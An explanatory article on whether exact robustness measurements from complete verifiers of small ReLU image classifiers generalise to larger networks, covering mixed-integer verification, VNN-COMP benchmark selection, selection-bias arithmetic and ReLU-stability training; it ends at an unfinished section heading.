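# Do exact robustness measurements on small neural networks hold for other networks?

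## What does an exact robustness measurement tell us, and why does it need a small network?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof, rather than testing, to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some range. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels as a list of numbers and computes a score, or logit, for each possible label. It predicts the label with the highest logit. Much of the test material comes from two public collections of small labelled images. MNIST contains grey handwritten digits, with 784 numbers per image, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object, with 3,072 numbers per image.

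A classifier that does well on ordinary test images can mislabel images that look almost identical to them. Researchers call these adversarial examples. They usually limit the allowed change with a radius, ε. Each pixel may change by at most ε, and all pixels may change at once. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, MNIST studies commonly use radii from 0.1 to 0.4, while CIFAR-10 studies use 2/255 or 8/255, which is two or eight steps on a scale of 256 brightness levels. Nobody can try every allowed image, because even with only two options for each of MNIST's 784 pixels, there would be 2^784 combinations.

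Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Attacks and proof methods can bound it from above and below with little computation. An attack searches for an adversarial example. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes which way each pixel should move to favour a wrong label, takes a small step, moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range, and repeats. If PGD finds a misclassified image, the network is not robust on that input, but if it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. The share of inputs still classified correctly after the attack, called the attack accuracy, is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A proof method certifies some inputs as robust and leaves the rest undecided, so the share it certifies, called the verified accuracy, is a lower bound.

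Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves an input robust or produces a counterexample. If it finishes on every test input, the two bounds meet. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, were the first to do this for an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. They also resolved every test image for three more networks of the same design, each trained for a larger radius. The table converts their reported errors to accuracies and lists them next to the best that earlier proof methods had achieved on the same networks.

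| Radius ε | Attack accuracy (PGD) | Robust accuracy (complete verifier) | Verified accuracy (earlier method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At ε = 0.1, PGD missed only 27 adversarial examples on the 10,000 test images, and the earlier proof method failed to certify 144 images that were robust. At ε = 0.4, PGD overstated robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points. It was far more likely to fail on images whose nearest adversarial example was at a distance close to ε.

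The measurement is exact only if the verifier finishes. If a time limit leaves some inputs undecided, a complete verifier gives only verified accuracy, which is a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) reports a CIFAR-10 network for which this bound is loose. At 8/255, 31.28% of test images survived PGD, but a complete verifier with 120 seconds per image proved only 7.09% robust, so the network's robust accuracy lies somewhere between the two figures.

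Robust accuracy also depends on a radius chosen beforehand. Two networks can have the same robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 even if most images lose robustness by 0.11 in one network and stay robust up to 0.2 in the other. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues therefore prefer to record the critical ε of each input: the largest radius at which the network still provably classifies that input correctly. A complete verifier can find it by binary search. Suppose the search begins between 0 and 0.4. The verifier first checks 0.2. If it proves the input robust there, it checks 0.3; if it finds a counterexample at 0.3, it checks 0.25, and so on, halving the interval each time. Every step is a full verification run, so Bosman and colleagues run several radii in parallel and cancel the runs that an earlier result makes unnecessary. Timeouts leave a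 margin of uncertainty in the critical ε, as they do in robust accuracy.

### The problem a verifier solves

The networks in question alternate two operations. Write $x$ for the input, and for each layer $i$ let $W_i$ be a table of weights and $b_i$ a list of constants, both fixed by training. Then

$$z_0 = x, \qquad \hat z_i = z_{i-1}W_i + b_i, \qquad z_i = \max(\hat z_i, 0).$$

The weighted sum is linear. The second operation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A unit is active when its input $\hat z$ is positive and inactive when $\hat z$ is negative. The last layer has no ReLU, and its values are the logits $f(x)$.

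For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, verification is a minimisation:

$$\min_{x',\; \hat y \neq y} \; f(x')_y - f(x')_{\hat y} \qquad \text{subject to } |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } j.$$

An exact robustness measurement finds the smallest margin by which the correct label beats the best wrong one, over all allowed images. If this minimum is negative, an adversarial example exists, and if it is positive, the input is robust. An attack evaluates the margin only at particular images, so the lowest margin it finds is never below the true minimum and can be well above it. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) compared the PGD attack with a near-exact reference on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that PGD's margin was too high by an average of 0.204 at a radius of 0.03 and 0.17 at a radius of 0.01.

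Without the ReLUs, the network would be linear and the minimisation would be a linear program, which standard software could solve quickly. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs whose state can change within the allowed range.

To find out which ones those are, a verifier first computes bounds on the input of every unit. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest value through the network layer by layer. Xiao and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network whose input $z$ lies between 0 and 1. Two hidden units receive $z + 2$ and $2 - z$, and the output adds them. Interval arithmetic puts the first unit in [2, 3] and the second in [1, 2], so adding the lowest values and then the highest values gives [3, 5] for the output. The true output is always 4, because $(z + 2) + (2 - z) = 4$. The interval contains the true value but is loose, because it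 combines the lowest value of the first unit, which occurs at $z = 0$, with the lowest value of the second, which occurs at $z = 1$, although no single input produces both.

Both hidden units in the example are stable because their inputs stay positive over the whole allowed range. Each ReLU can therefore be dropped, so the two $z$ terms cancel and the bound tightens to exactly 4. A unit whose input stays negative is also stable, and its output is zero throughout the range. A unit whose input can be positive or negative within the allowed range is unstable, and the verifier may have to check both cases.

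Loose bounds make stable units look unstable. If the example had another unit whose input was the sum minus 4.5, its true input would always be −0.5, so it would always be inactive. But with the interval [3, 5] for the sum, the unit's input appears to range from −1.5 to 0.5, and a verifier relying on that interval would have to treat the unit as undecided. The error also grows with depth. In the first layer of a three-layer MNIST network that Xiao and colleagues examined, interval arithmetic and the complete verifier's slower, tighter calculation both gave an average of 61 unstable units per image. In the third layer, interval arithmetic gave 70 and the verifier's calculation gave 32.

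### One binary variable per unstable unit

Tjeng and colleagues turn what remains into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take an unstable unit with input $v$, output $w$, and bounds $l < 0 < u$ on the input. Introduce a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1, and require

$$w \ge v, \qquad w \ge 0, \qquad w \le u\,a, \qquad w \le v - l(1-a).$$

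When $a = 1$, the last condition becomes $w \le v$, which together with $w \ge v$ forces $w = v$, so the unit is active. When $a = 0$, the third condition becomes $w \le 0$, which together with $w \ge 0$ forces $w = 0$, so the unit is inactive. The four inequalities therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. Stable units don't need the variable $a$, so tight bounds are worth the time they take to compute because they show more units to be stable.

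If the solver may also give $a$ a fractional value, the program becomes an ordinary linear program again, which is easy to solve. This relaxation allows outputs that the real network never produces. For example, with $l = -1$ and $u = 2$, an input of $v = 0$ should give $w = 0$, but with $a = 1/3$ the inequalities allow any $w$ from 0 to 2/3. The minimum over this larger set is never higher than the true minimum, so a positive relaxed minimum is still a valid proof of robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive.

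With $k$ unstable units there are up to $2^k$ combinations of zeros and ones, and each combination leaves one linear program. Solvers rarely go through them all, because they use branch and bound. They fix one unit as active, then as inactive, compute the relaxed minimum for each half, and discard every combination in a half whose minimum is positive. The ε = 0.1 network in the table above has 4,804 ReLUs, of which about 121 were unstable for an average test image. That gives up to $2^{121}$ combinations, a 37-digit number, but the solver examined a mean of 1.91 branches per image and a median of zero. The full test set took about ten hours on eight processor cores.

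That network was trained by minimising a computed bound on the worst-case loss, which tends to leave few unstable units. Tjeng and colleagues also tested a network of the same design after adversarial training, which uses images altered by PGD. It averaged 546 unstable units, and verification took 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 for the first network. A third network had ten times as many ReLUs (48,064) but only 312 unstable ones, and took 46 seconds. Total size therefore matters less than the number of unstable units, though a larger network trained in the same way will usually have more of them. A larger radius also increases their number, because it widens every interval.

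Verifiers have improved a good deal since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds on graphics processors and uses them in branch and bound. It still uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks. The growth in the number of cases is still a problem. Li and colleagues timed a mixed-integer solver on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that run times rose almost exponentially with the number of binary variables, from milliseconds to hundreds of seconds over a range of fewer than about 180 variables. Many runs reached the 2,500-second limit. Their own method is faster but not strictly complete, because it stops once its lower and upper bounds on the minimum are within a chosen distance of each other.

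### Why no clever algorithm is likely to remove the limit

There is a theoretical reason to expect some growth of this kind. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

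The argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to make each of a set of variables true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". If true is coded as 1 and false as 0, a unit that computes $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$ outputs 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 when none is. A negated variable enters as $1 - q$. The network adds up the outputs for all $n$ clauses, so the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input of 0s and 1s makes the sum $n$. Any program that could always decide quickly which outputs a network can reach would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

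The original 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues had two gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. First, network inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs a component that rejects anything between 0 and 1, but the one in the 2017 paper accepted intermediate values. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with $\max(0, \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0, x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$, which equals zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. (Katz and colleagues fixed this differently in a later version.) Second, the original proof used the input itself as the solution to check, without showing that it can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active and inactive units, which leaves only a linear program to solve.

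The repaired theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, where the problem stays NP-hard. The same argument shows that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is held below a fixed limit. Katz and colleagues noted that NP-completeness describes the worst case. Their program proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, deciding most units without splitting them into cases. If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on every network.

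### What "exact" covers

Even a finished measurement is exact only in a limited sense, because most verifiers model the network with real-number arithmetic, whereas a computer running the network rounds at each step. Ladner and colleagues addressed this problem in the rules for the 2026 competition. Earlier editions had accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, both correctly under the rules. The new rules require a counterexample to stay strictly within the allowed inputs, and count it as a definite refutation only if a fixed reference program also produces the violating output with no tolerance. Cases very near the boundary can still give different results on another machine. This probably changes a robust accuracy over thousands of images only slightly, but it does affect images whose critical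 ε is almost equal to the chosen radius.

The more serious limit is that an exact measurement applies only to the network it was made on. The weights enter the mixed-integer program as constants, so the proof no longer applies if the network is retrained from another random start or given another layer. Of the two MNIST networks with the same design, the first has a robust accuracy of 95.62% at ε = 0.1. For the second, which went through adversarial training, the solver ran out of time on 3% of the images, so its robust accuracy is known only to lie between 92.79% and 95.79%. These figures therefore don't show which network is more robust. We need other evidence to tell whether a result from a network small enough to verify fully also holds for one that is too large.

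## How does the solver's reach decide which networks get measured?

A researcher who wants an exact robustness figure has to pick a network on which the verifier will finish. The researcher narrows what gets measured by choosing the dataset, the type of network, its size, the training method, the radius and, finally, the individual images. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) give an unusually broad view of these choices in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. They ran eight complete verifiers, five on CPUs and three on GPUs, on 79 image classifiers. They used 100 images for each network, and each combination of network, image and radius was one task with a one-hour limit. The whole study took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

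### Dataset and architecture

Of the 79 networks, 41 classify MNIST digits and 38 classify CIFAR-10 photographs. König and colleagues took all of them from earlier work on verification, because they wanted a collection that resembled the networks people usually test verifiers on. That is sensible for comparing tools, but it limits the collection to networks that verification researchers had already chosen to study, so the 79 are not a sample of the classifiers that people train for other reasons.

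The next obstacle is that a verifier may not support the network's structure. König and colleagues ran five CPU verifiers on 2,500 CIFAR-10 tasks with plain ReLU networks. Each verifier failed on at least 1,400 of them, either because it didn't support the network's structure or because it stopped with an unexplained error. The team used a common interface for all five, so some of these failures might disappear if each tool ran in its own standalone version. The CPU verifiers did worse on other kinds of network. They solved 5 of 500 tasks on networks with max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, and none of the 1,200 CIFAR-10 tasks on networks that replace the ReLU with a smooth curve (a sigmoid or tanh function). The GPU verifiers solved 1,044 of those 1,200, so this obstacle shrinks as the tools improve.

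### Size, and how the competition picks its benchmarks

The best record of network size comes from VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the competition grew from five benchmarks (sets of related tasks) with simple networks in 2020 to twelve in 2022, with networks of up to 140 million parameters (weights and constants). In 2021 only competing teams could propose benchmarks. From 2022 a team could also endorse an outsider's proposal, which let people from industry take part without entering a tool.

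The competing teams also decide which benchmarks count most. In 2024, the organisers split the competition into two tracks (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks under the same rule (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The time limits in one benchmark may total at most six hours, enough for, say, 100 tasks of 3.6 minutes each.

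Nobody recorded why the teams voted as they did, but the results fit the idea that teams vote for benchmarks their tools can handle. At least five of the seven final tools have results on 15 of the 16 regular benchmarks, but on only one of the nine extended benchmarks.

The table shows eight of the 25 benchmarks from 2025. "Solved" means the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, either proved the property or found a valid counterexample.

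| Benchmark (track) | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Tasks | Proofs / counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance (regular) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 / 47 | 100% |
| TLL Verify Bench, lattice-shaped networks (regular) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 15 / 17 | 100% |
| cGAN, image generators (regular) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 9 / 12 | 100% |
| CORA, small image classifiers (regular) | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 22 / 131 | 85.0% |
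| CIFAR-100 image classifiers (regular) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 / 29 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier (regular) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 / 38 | 87.5% |
| ViT, small vision transformers (extended) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 / 0 | 62.5% |
| VGG16 image classifier (extended) | 138 million | 1 pixel up to all 150,528 values | 18 | 17 / 1 | 100% |

Another tool, NNV, reported proofs for 95% of the CIFAR-100 tasks. When the organisers accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth, 19 of its 190 proofs turned out to be wrong, so the table uses the winner's results throughout.

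The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but many of their weights are zero, and they have only two inputs. With so few inputs, a verifier can divide the input range into small boxes and check each one. This doesn't work for a CIFAR image, because halving the range of each of its 3,072 values just once would produce 2^3072 boxes. The verifier has to split unstable ReLUs instead.

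The regular track's classifiers therefore have at most a few million parameters when the whole image may change. The competition's "large" CIFAR-100 network is almost a standard ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design. One regular benchmark, Metaroom, has a larger classifier, with 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs, but it allows only very small changes to the images, equivalent to moving a camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turning it by a tiny fraction of a degree.

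α,β-CROWN solved all 18 tasks for VGG16, a large, well-known classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection, but this doesn't show that anyone can measure the network's robust accuracy at a radius such as 2/255. The tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and a random procedure picked the pixels for the tasks in between. Kaulen and colleagues give neither the radii nor the number of tasks in which every value may change. If a task allows only one pixel to change, or allows every pixel to change by a minute amount, nearly all ReLUs can stay stable even in a very large network.

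The competition results also depend on preparation. Brix, Müller and colleagues note that teams may tune their tools to each benchmark, and that in practice they tuned them to each network. König and colleagues used default settings, as an outside user probably would. In the 2022 competition, β-CROWN (part of the tool that won in 2025) beat every other GPU verifier almost everywhere. With default settings, it solved 1,828 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 ReLU tasks, while its rival BaDNB solved 2,332. The two comparisons also used different networks, so the reversal could be due to the settings, the networks or both. Either way, whether a network counts as measurable depends partly on which tool a researcher picks and how much effort they put into tuning it.

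### Training, radius and images

The networks that König and colleagues collected were trained in several ways. By the labels in their list, 38 of the 79 had ordinary training, 26 had adversarial training with PGD, and only 15 had some form of certified training, even though this field emphasizes it. The mix of training methods changes with network size. The two CIFAR-100 networks in the competition, which are among the largest with every pixel free to change, were trained with CROWN, a fast method for computing bounds. They therefore differ from a small, ordinarily trained MNIST network in training as well as in size.

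A large radius can also exclude tasks. König and colleagues used ε = 0.012 (about 3/255) for their main analysis, then tried nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, all very small for MNIST. When they ran the two best CPU verifiers on the MNIST ReLU networks at ε = 0.2, the number of unsolved tasks roughly doubled, from 1,447 to 2,971 out of 5,000 (2,500 for each tool). A study that needs the verifier to finish on every image will therefore tend to use small radii, and a ranking of networks at a small radius may not hold at a larger one.

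The last exclusion happens within a single network, when the verifier runs out of time on some images. On the CIFAR-10 ReLU tasks, at least one GPU verifier decided 2,364 of 2,500, finding counterexamples for 2,262 and proofs for 102. Of the decided tasks, 4.3% are robust. Because there are so few proofs, the 136 undecided tasks could more than double that share. The true share would be 9.5% if all of them were robust and 4.1% if none were.

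On MNIST, the GPU verifiers decided 2,308 of 2,500 ReLU tasks and proved robustness in 2,180 of those (94.5%). They found counterexamples in the other 128, while the CPU verifiers found 169 on the same 2,500 tasks. Unless the tools contradict each other, at least 41 of the 192 tasks that the GPU verifiers left undecided have counterexamples. At most 93.2% of all 2,500 tasks are then robust, so dropping the undecided tasks overstates robustness by at least 1.2 percentage points.

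The competition goes further and removes images on purpose. For CIFAR-100, the designers left out images that a quick bound computation could prove robust, and kept a small proportion, about 18%, that have adversarial examples. For the vision transformers, they removed both the easy proofs and the images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. This makes for a good contest between tools, but the 62.5% for the transformers is the share of deliberately difficult images that α,β-CROWN could settle, not verified accuracy.

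### The error from choosing among networks

All of these choices can produce selection bias, and a short formula gives its size. Let $R$ be the robustness of a network, for example its mean critical ε, and let $S$ be 1 if a researcher can measure the network exactly and 0 if not. The study reports the average over measurable networks, $E[R \mid S=1]$. The question is usually about the average over all networks, $E[R]$. The covariance of $R$ and $S$, which is positive when measurable networks tend to be more robust than the others, is

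$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,S) = E[RS] - E[R]\,P(S=1).$$

Since $S$ is either 0 or 1, only measurable networks contribute to $E[RS]$, which therefore equals $E[R \mid S=1]\,P(S=1)$. Putting this in and dividing by $P(S=1)$ gives

$$E[R \mid S=1] - E[R] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,S)}{P(S=1)}.$$

In an example with invented numbers, the solver can measure 20 of 100 networks, and their mean critical ε is 0.02. The other 80 have a mean of 0.01. The study reports 0.02, but the true average is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.012, so the study's figure is too high by 0.008. The formula gives the same error, since the covariance is 0.004 − 0.012 × 0.2 = 0.0016, and dividing by 0.2 gives 0.008.

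Now suppose that the 80 unmeasurable networks are the more robust ones, with a mean of 0.03. The study still reports 0.020, but the true average is now 0.028, or 0.008 higher. The 20 measured networks are the same in both cases, so measuring them more precisely can't show which case we are in.

The same error also equals the unmeasured share times the gap between the two groups, here 0.8 × 0.01. If a verifier finishes on 95 of 100 networks, the error is only 5% of the gap, so even a wide gap moves the average little. If it finishes on 2 of 100, the error is 98% of the gap. For networks the size of VGG16, with every pixel allowed to change within an ordinary radius, the share that can be measured may well be close to zero.

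The formula needs a defined population, which published studies seldom specify. An average over the 79 networks of König and colleagues describes networks in the verification literature. The average over image classifiers in commercial use would be a different quantity, with a different covariance.

### Are robust networks harder to verify?

The direction of the error depends on whether robust networks tend to be easier or harder to verify, and there are reasons to expect either.

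When an image has an adversarial example, the verifier can stop as soon as it finds one. Several of the tools that König and colleagues tested search for counterexamples mainly because this can end the run early. When an image is robust, the verifier must rule out every case, which makes fragile networks easier to measure. But if the correct label wins by a wide margin, a relaxation is often enough for the proof, with little or no splitting into cases. The images that take longest to verify should therefore be those near the boundary, which are only just robust or only just not. Making a network more robust can move its images away from that boundary or move more of them onto it.

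The evidence on whole networks is divided in the same way. Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training made their networks take more computation to verify. Tjeng and colleagues compared two highly robust MNIST networks, and the adversarially trained one took far longer to verify than the one with certified training. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, studied networks whose weights and unit outputs take only two values, and found that the more robust networks were faster to verify.

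The collection of König and colleagues offers a rougher check. On the CIFAR-10 ReLU tasks, the CPU verifiers found 42% as many counterexamples as the GPU verifiers (946 against 2,262), but only 25% as many proofs of robustness (26 against 102). That fits the idea that weaker tools fail on robust images first. But the evidence is weak, because the CPU tools also failed to read many of the networks, and those networks may have been unusually robust or unusually fragile.

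I would not combine these results into a general rule, because the comparison by Tjeng and colleagues suggests that how easily a verifier finishes depends more on how a network became robust than on how robust it is. A study that leaves out adversarially trained networks because they take too long to verify probably understates the robustness of the population it drew from. A study that leaves out large networks with ordinary training, which are often fragile, probably overstates it.

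### Changing a network to suit the verifier

Researchers can measure only some networks and leave them all unchanged, or they can change a network until the verifier finishes on it. In the second case, the measurement is exact for the changed network rather than the one they set out to study.

The competition has several examples. The designers of the ViT benchmark reduced the number of layers and attention heads (the components that let a transformer relate parts of an image to each other) and swapped one type of normalisation for another. The resulting networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. For an object-detection benchmark, the same team replaced the main part of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network. A benchmark on database software originally involved a tree of small networks, in which one network selected which other to use. Verifiers could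 not handle that switch, so the designers trained a single larger network to do the whole job. In the language benchmark, the verified network is a classifier with 128 hidden units that takes the output of a much larger language model as its input, so the proofs don't cover the language model.

Write $R'$ for the robustness of a network after such a change, and let $S$ now be 1 if the changed version is measurable. The difference between what the study reports and the average robustness of the original networks has two parts:

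$$E[R' \mid S=1] - E[R] = E[R' - R \mid S=1] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,S)}{P(S=1)}.$$

The first term is the effect of the change on the networks that end up in the study, and the second is the selection error from before. In the invented example, suppose researchers retrain the 80 unmeasurable networks until the verifier finishes on all of them, and this raises their mean critical ε from 0.01 to 0.03. Every network is now measurable, so the selection term is zero. The study reports a mean of 0.028, while the original 100 networks average 0.012. The error is twice as large as it was when 80 networks were missing, and a reader could not detect it from the completion rate, which is now 100%.

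A change to a network can also leave its robustness exactly the same. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built a competition benchmark with ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs while computing the same outputs. The rewritten network is harder to verify, although $R' = R$ for every input. They wanted to make old benchmarks difficult again, but their result also shows that ease of verification depends partly on how a network is written, not only on the function it computes. Rewriting a network to have fewer unstable ReLUs and the same outputs would make it easier to measure without adding any error.

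Retraining gives no such guarantee, because it produces new weights and so a new function. To measure the first term, a researcher would need the robustness of the same network with and without the change, but the verifier usually doesn't finish on the unchanged version.

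## What do sparsity and ReLU-stability training change in a network?

Xiao and colleagues set out to train networks that a complete verifier could finish checking. They added their changes one at a time and tested the network after each, so their 2018 results show how each change affected accuracy and verification time.

Their standard MNIST network has two convolutional layers, which slide small sets of weights across the image, followed by a layer of 100 units, with 4,804 ReLUs in all. After adversarial training at ε = 0.1, its test accuracy was 99.17% and its accuracy under attack was 95.04%. An average of 1,518 ReLUs per image, almost a third, were unstable. The mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, given an hour per image, proved only 19 of the first 100 test images robust.

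### The changes, step by step

The team began with ℓ1 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss equal to a small constant times the sum of the absolute values of all weights. This drives many weights close to zero. For MNIST the constant was 0.00002, the largest value that did not hurt test accuracy.

Sparser weights leave the solver with fewer variables. They also narrow the range of each unit's input. If a first-layer unit has weights $w_j$ and each pixel moves by at most ε, the unit's input changes by

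$$\Big|\sum_j w_j (x'_j - x_j)\Big| \le \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The unit can be unstable only if its input on the original image is closer to zero than ε times the sum of its absolute weights. For example, if the input is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and the absolute weights add up to 8, the input can range from −0.3 to 1.3 and the unit is unstable. If they add up to 4, the range is 0.1 to 0.9 and the unit is stable. Adversarial training already favours sparse weights to some extent because smaller weights limit how much an attacker can change the unit's input. That effect was too weak here, and the explicit penalty cut the number of unstable ReLUs from 1,518 to 505.

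Next, the team set every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero. This hardly changed the number of unstable units, but it cut the time to set up each image's problem from 79 to 19 seconds and the time to solve it from 22 to 12 seconds.

They then removed ReLUs that rarely switch. They replaced a ReLU with zero if fewer than 10% of training images activated it, and let its input pass through unchanged if fewer than 10% left it inactive. Unlike a verifier's removal of stable ReLUs, this pruning changes the output for the minority of images that used the other state, though test accuracy fell by only 0.05 points.

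The last change is a new term in the training loss, which Xiao and colleagues call RS loss. A unit with upper bound $u$ and lower bound $l$ on its input is stable when both have the same sign, that is, when $u \cdot l$ is positive. A plain count of unstable units would be useless as a penalty, because it jumps between whole numbers and gives training no slope to follow. They used a smooth substitute for each unit:

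$$-\tanh(1 + u \cdot l).$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. A stable unit with bounds 1 and 2 contributes −tanh(3), about −1, and an unstable unit with bounds −1 and 2 contributes −tanh(−1), about 0.76. Training lowers the total by increasing $u \cdot l$, which moves one of the two bounds towards zero and then past it. The slope is steepest at $u \cdot l = -1$ and almost zero for large negative products, such as that of a unit with bounds −3 and 3, so the loss acts mainly on units that are already fairly close to stable.

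The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to run during training. Interval arithmetic overcounts unstable units, so the loss also penalises some stable ones and restricts the network more than necessary.

The table gives results for the MNIST network (ε = 0.1) at every step. The verifier had 120 seconds per image and ran on all 10,000 test images, except in the first row, where it had an hour for each of 100 images.

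| Training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Verified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Solving time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1 regularisation | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| + removal of small weights | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
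| + stability loss | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

Verified accuracy rose from 19% to 94%, while test accuracy fell by half a percentage point and attack accuracy did not fall. The number of unstable ReLUs fell from 278 to 101, which divides the worst-case search by 2^177 according to the formula in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), but the measured solving time fell only by a factor of 13.

The stability loss in the last row has a weight of 0.00012. With a larger weight of 0.0005, the network had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as one trained without the loss, and the verifier ran 65 times faster, but test accuracy was 1.00 point lower.

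### Is the stabilised network more robust?

To isolate the effect of the stability loss, Xiao and colleagues trained a pair of networks for each of five combinations of dataset and radius. Both networks in a pair had all the other changes, but only the stabilised network was trained with the stability loss. The stabilised network had higher verified accuracy than the control in all five pairs.

This does not show which network is more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on some images. Attack accuracy and the counterexamples the verifier found each give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the table uses the lower of the two as the top of each range.

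| Dataset and radius | Test accuracy, control / stabilised | Attack accuracy, control / stabilised | Robust accuracy, control | Robust accuracy, stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% / 98.68% | 95.12% / 95.13% | 91.58–94.45% | 94.33–94.38% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% / 98.10% | 93.14% / 93.14% | 86.45–90.71% | 89.79–89.98% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% / 97.33% | 91.64% / 92.05% | 77.99–83.83% | 80.68–81.70% |
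| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% / 61.12% | 51.58% / 49.92% | 45.53–50.23% | 45.93–47.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% / 40.45% | 31.28% / 26.78% | 7.09–31.28% | 20.27–22.74% |

In all five rows, the stabilised network's range lies inside the control's. The stability loss made the measurement much more precise, but it could have raised or lowered robust accuracy in any row.

The most striking result is on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where verified accuracy nearly tripled, from 7.09% to 20.27%, while test accuracy fell by ten points and attack accuracy by four and a half. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in verified accuracy mainly to speed, since the verifier could now finish on far more images. If PGD gave the only upper bound, the stabilised network's robust accuracy would lie between 20.27% and 26.78%. The verifier's counterexamples lower the upper bound to 22.74%, but for the control they don't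 improve on PGD.

Which network is more robust depends on the control's unsettled images, the 24.19% of the test set that PGD failed to break and the verifier could not prove robust. If more than about 65% of them are robust, the control is the more robust network. If fewer than about 54% are, the stabilised network is. On the stabilised network, between 76% and 85% of the images that survived PGD were robust. If the same held for the control, its robust accuracy would be about 24–27%, higher than the stabilised network's. This is only a guess, because PGD may be less reliable on one network than on the other.

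Attack accuracy and verified accuracy can also rank networks of different sizes differently. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, Xiao and colleagues also trained a larger stabilised network with four convolutional layers. It had higher attack accuracy than the smaller one (93.25% against 92.05%) but much lower verified accuracy (59.60% against 80.68%). The larger network averaged 251 unstable ReLUs, against 102 for the smaller, and the verifier ran out of time on 24.1% of the images, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 59.60% to 83.70%. The team checked it on only the first 1,000 images because verification was slow. Attack accuracy isn't a safe way to rank the two networks either, because PGD overstated the smaller network's robust accuracy by at least ten points.

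### How much capacity can a network spare?

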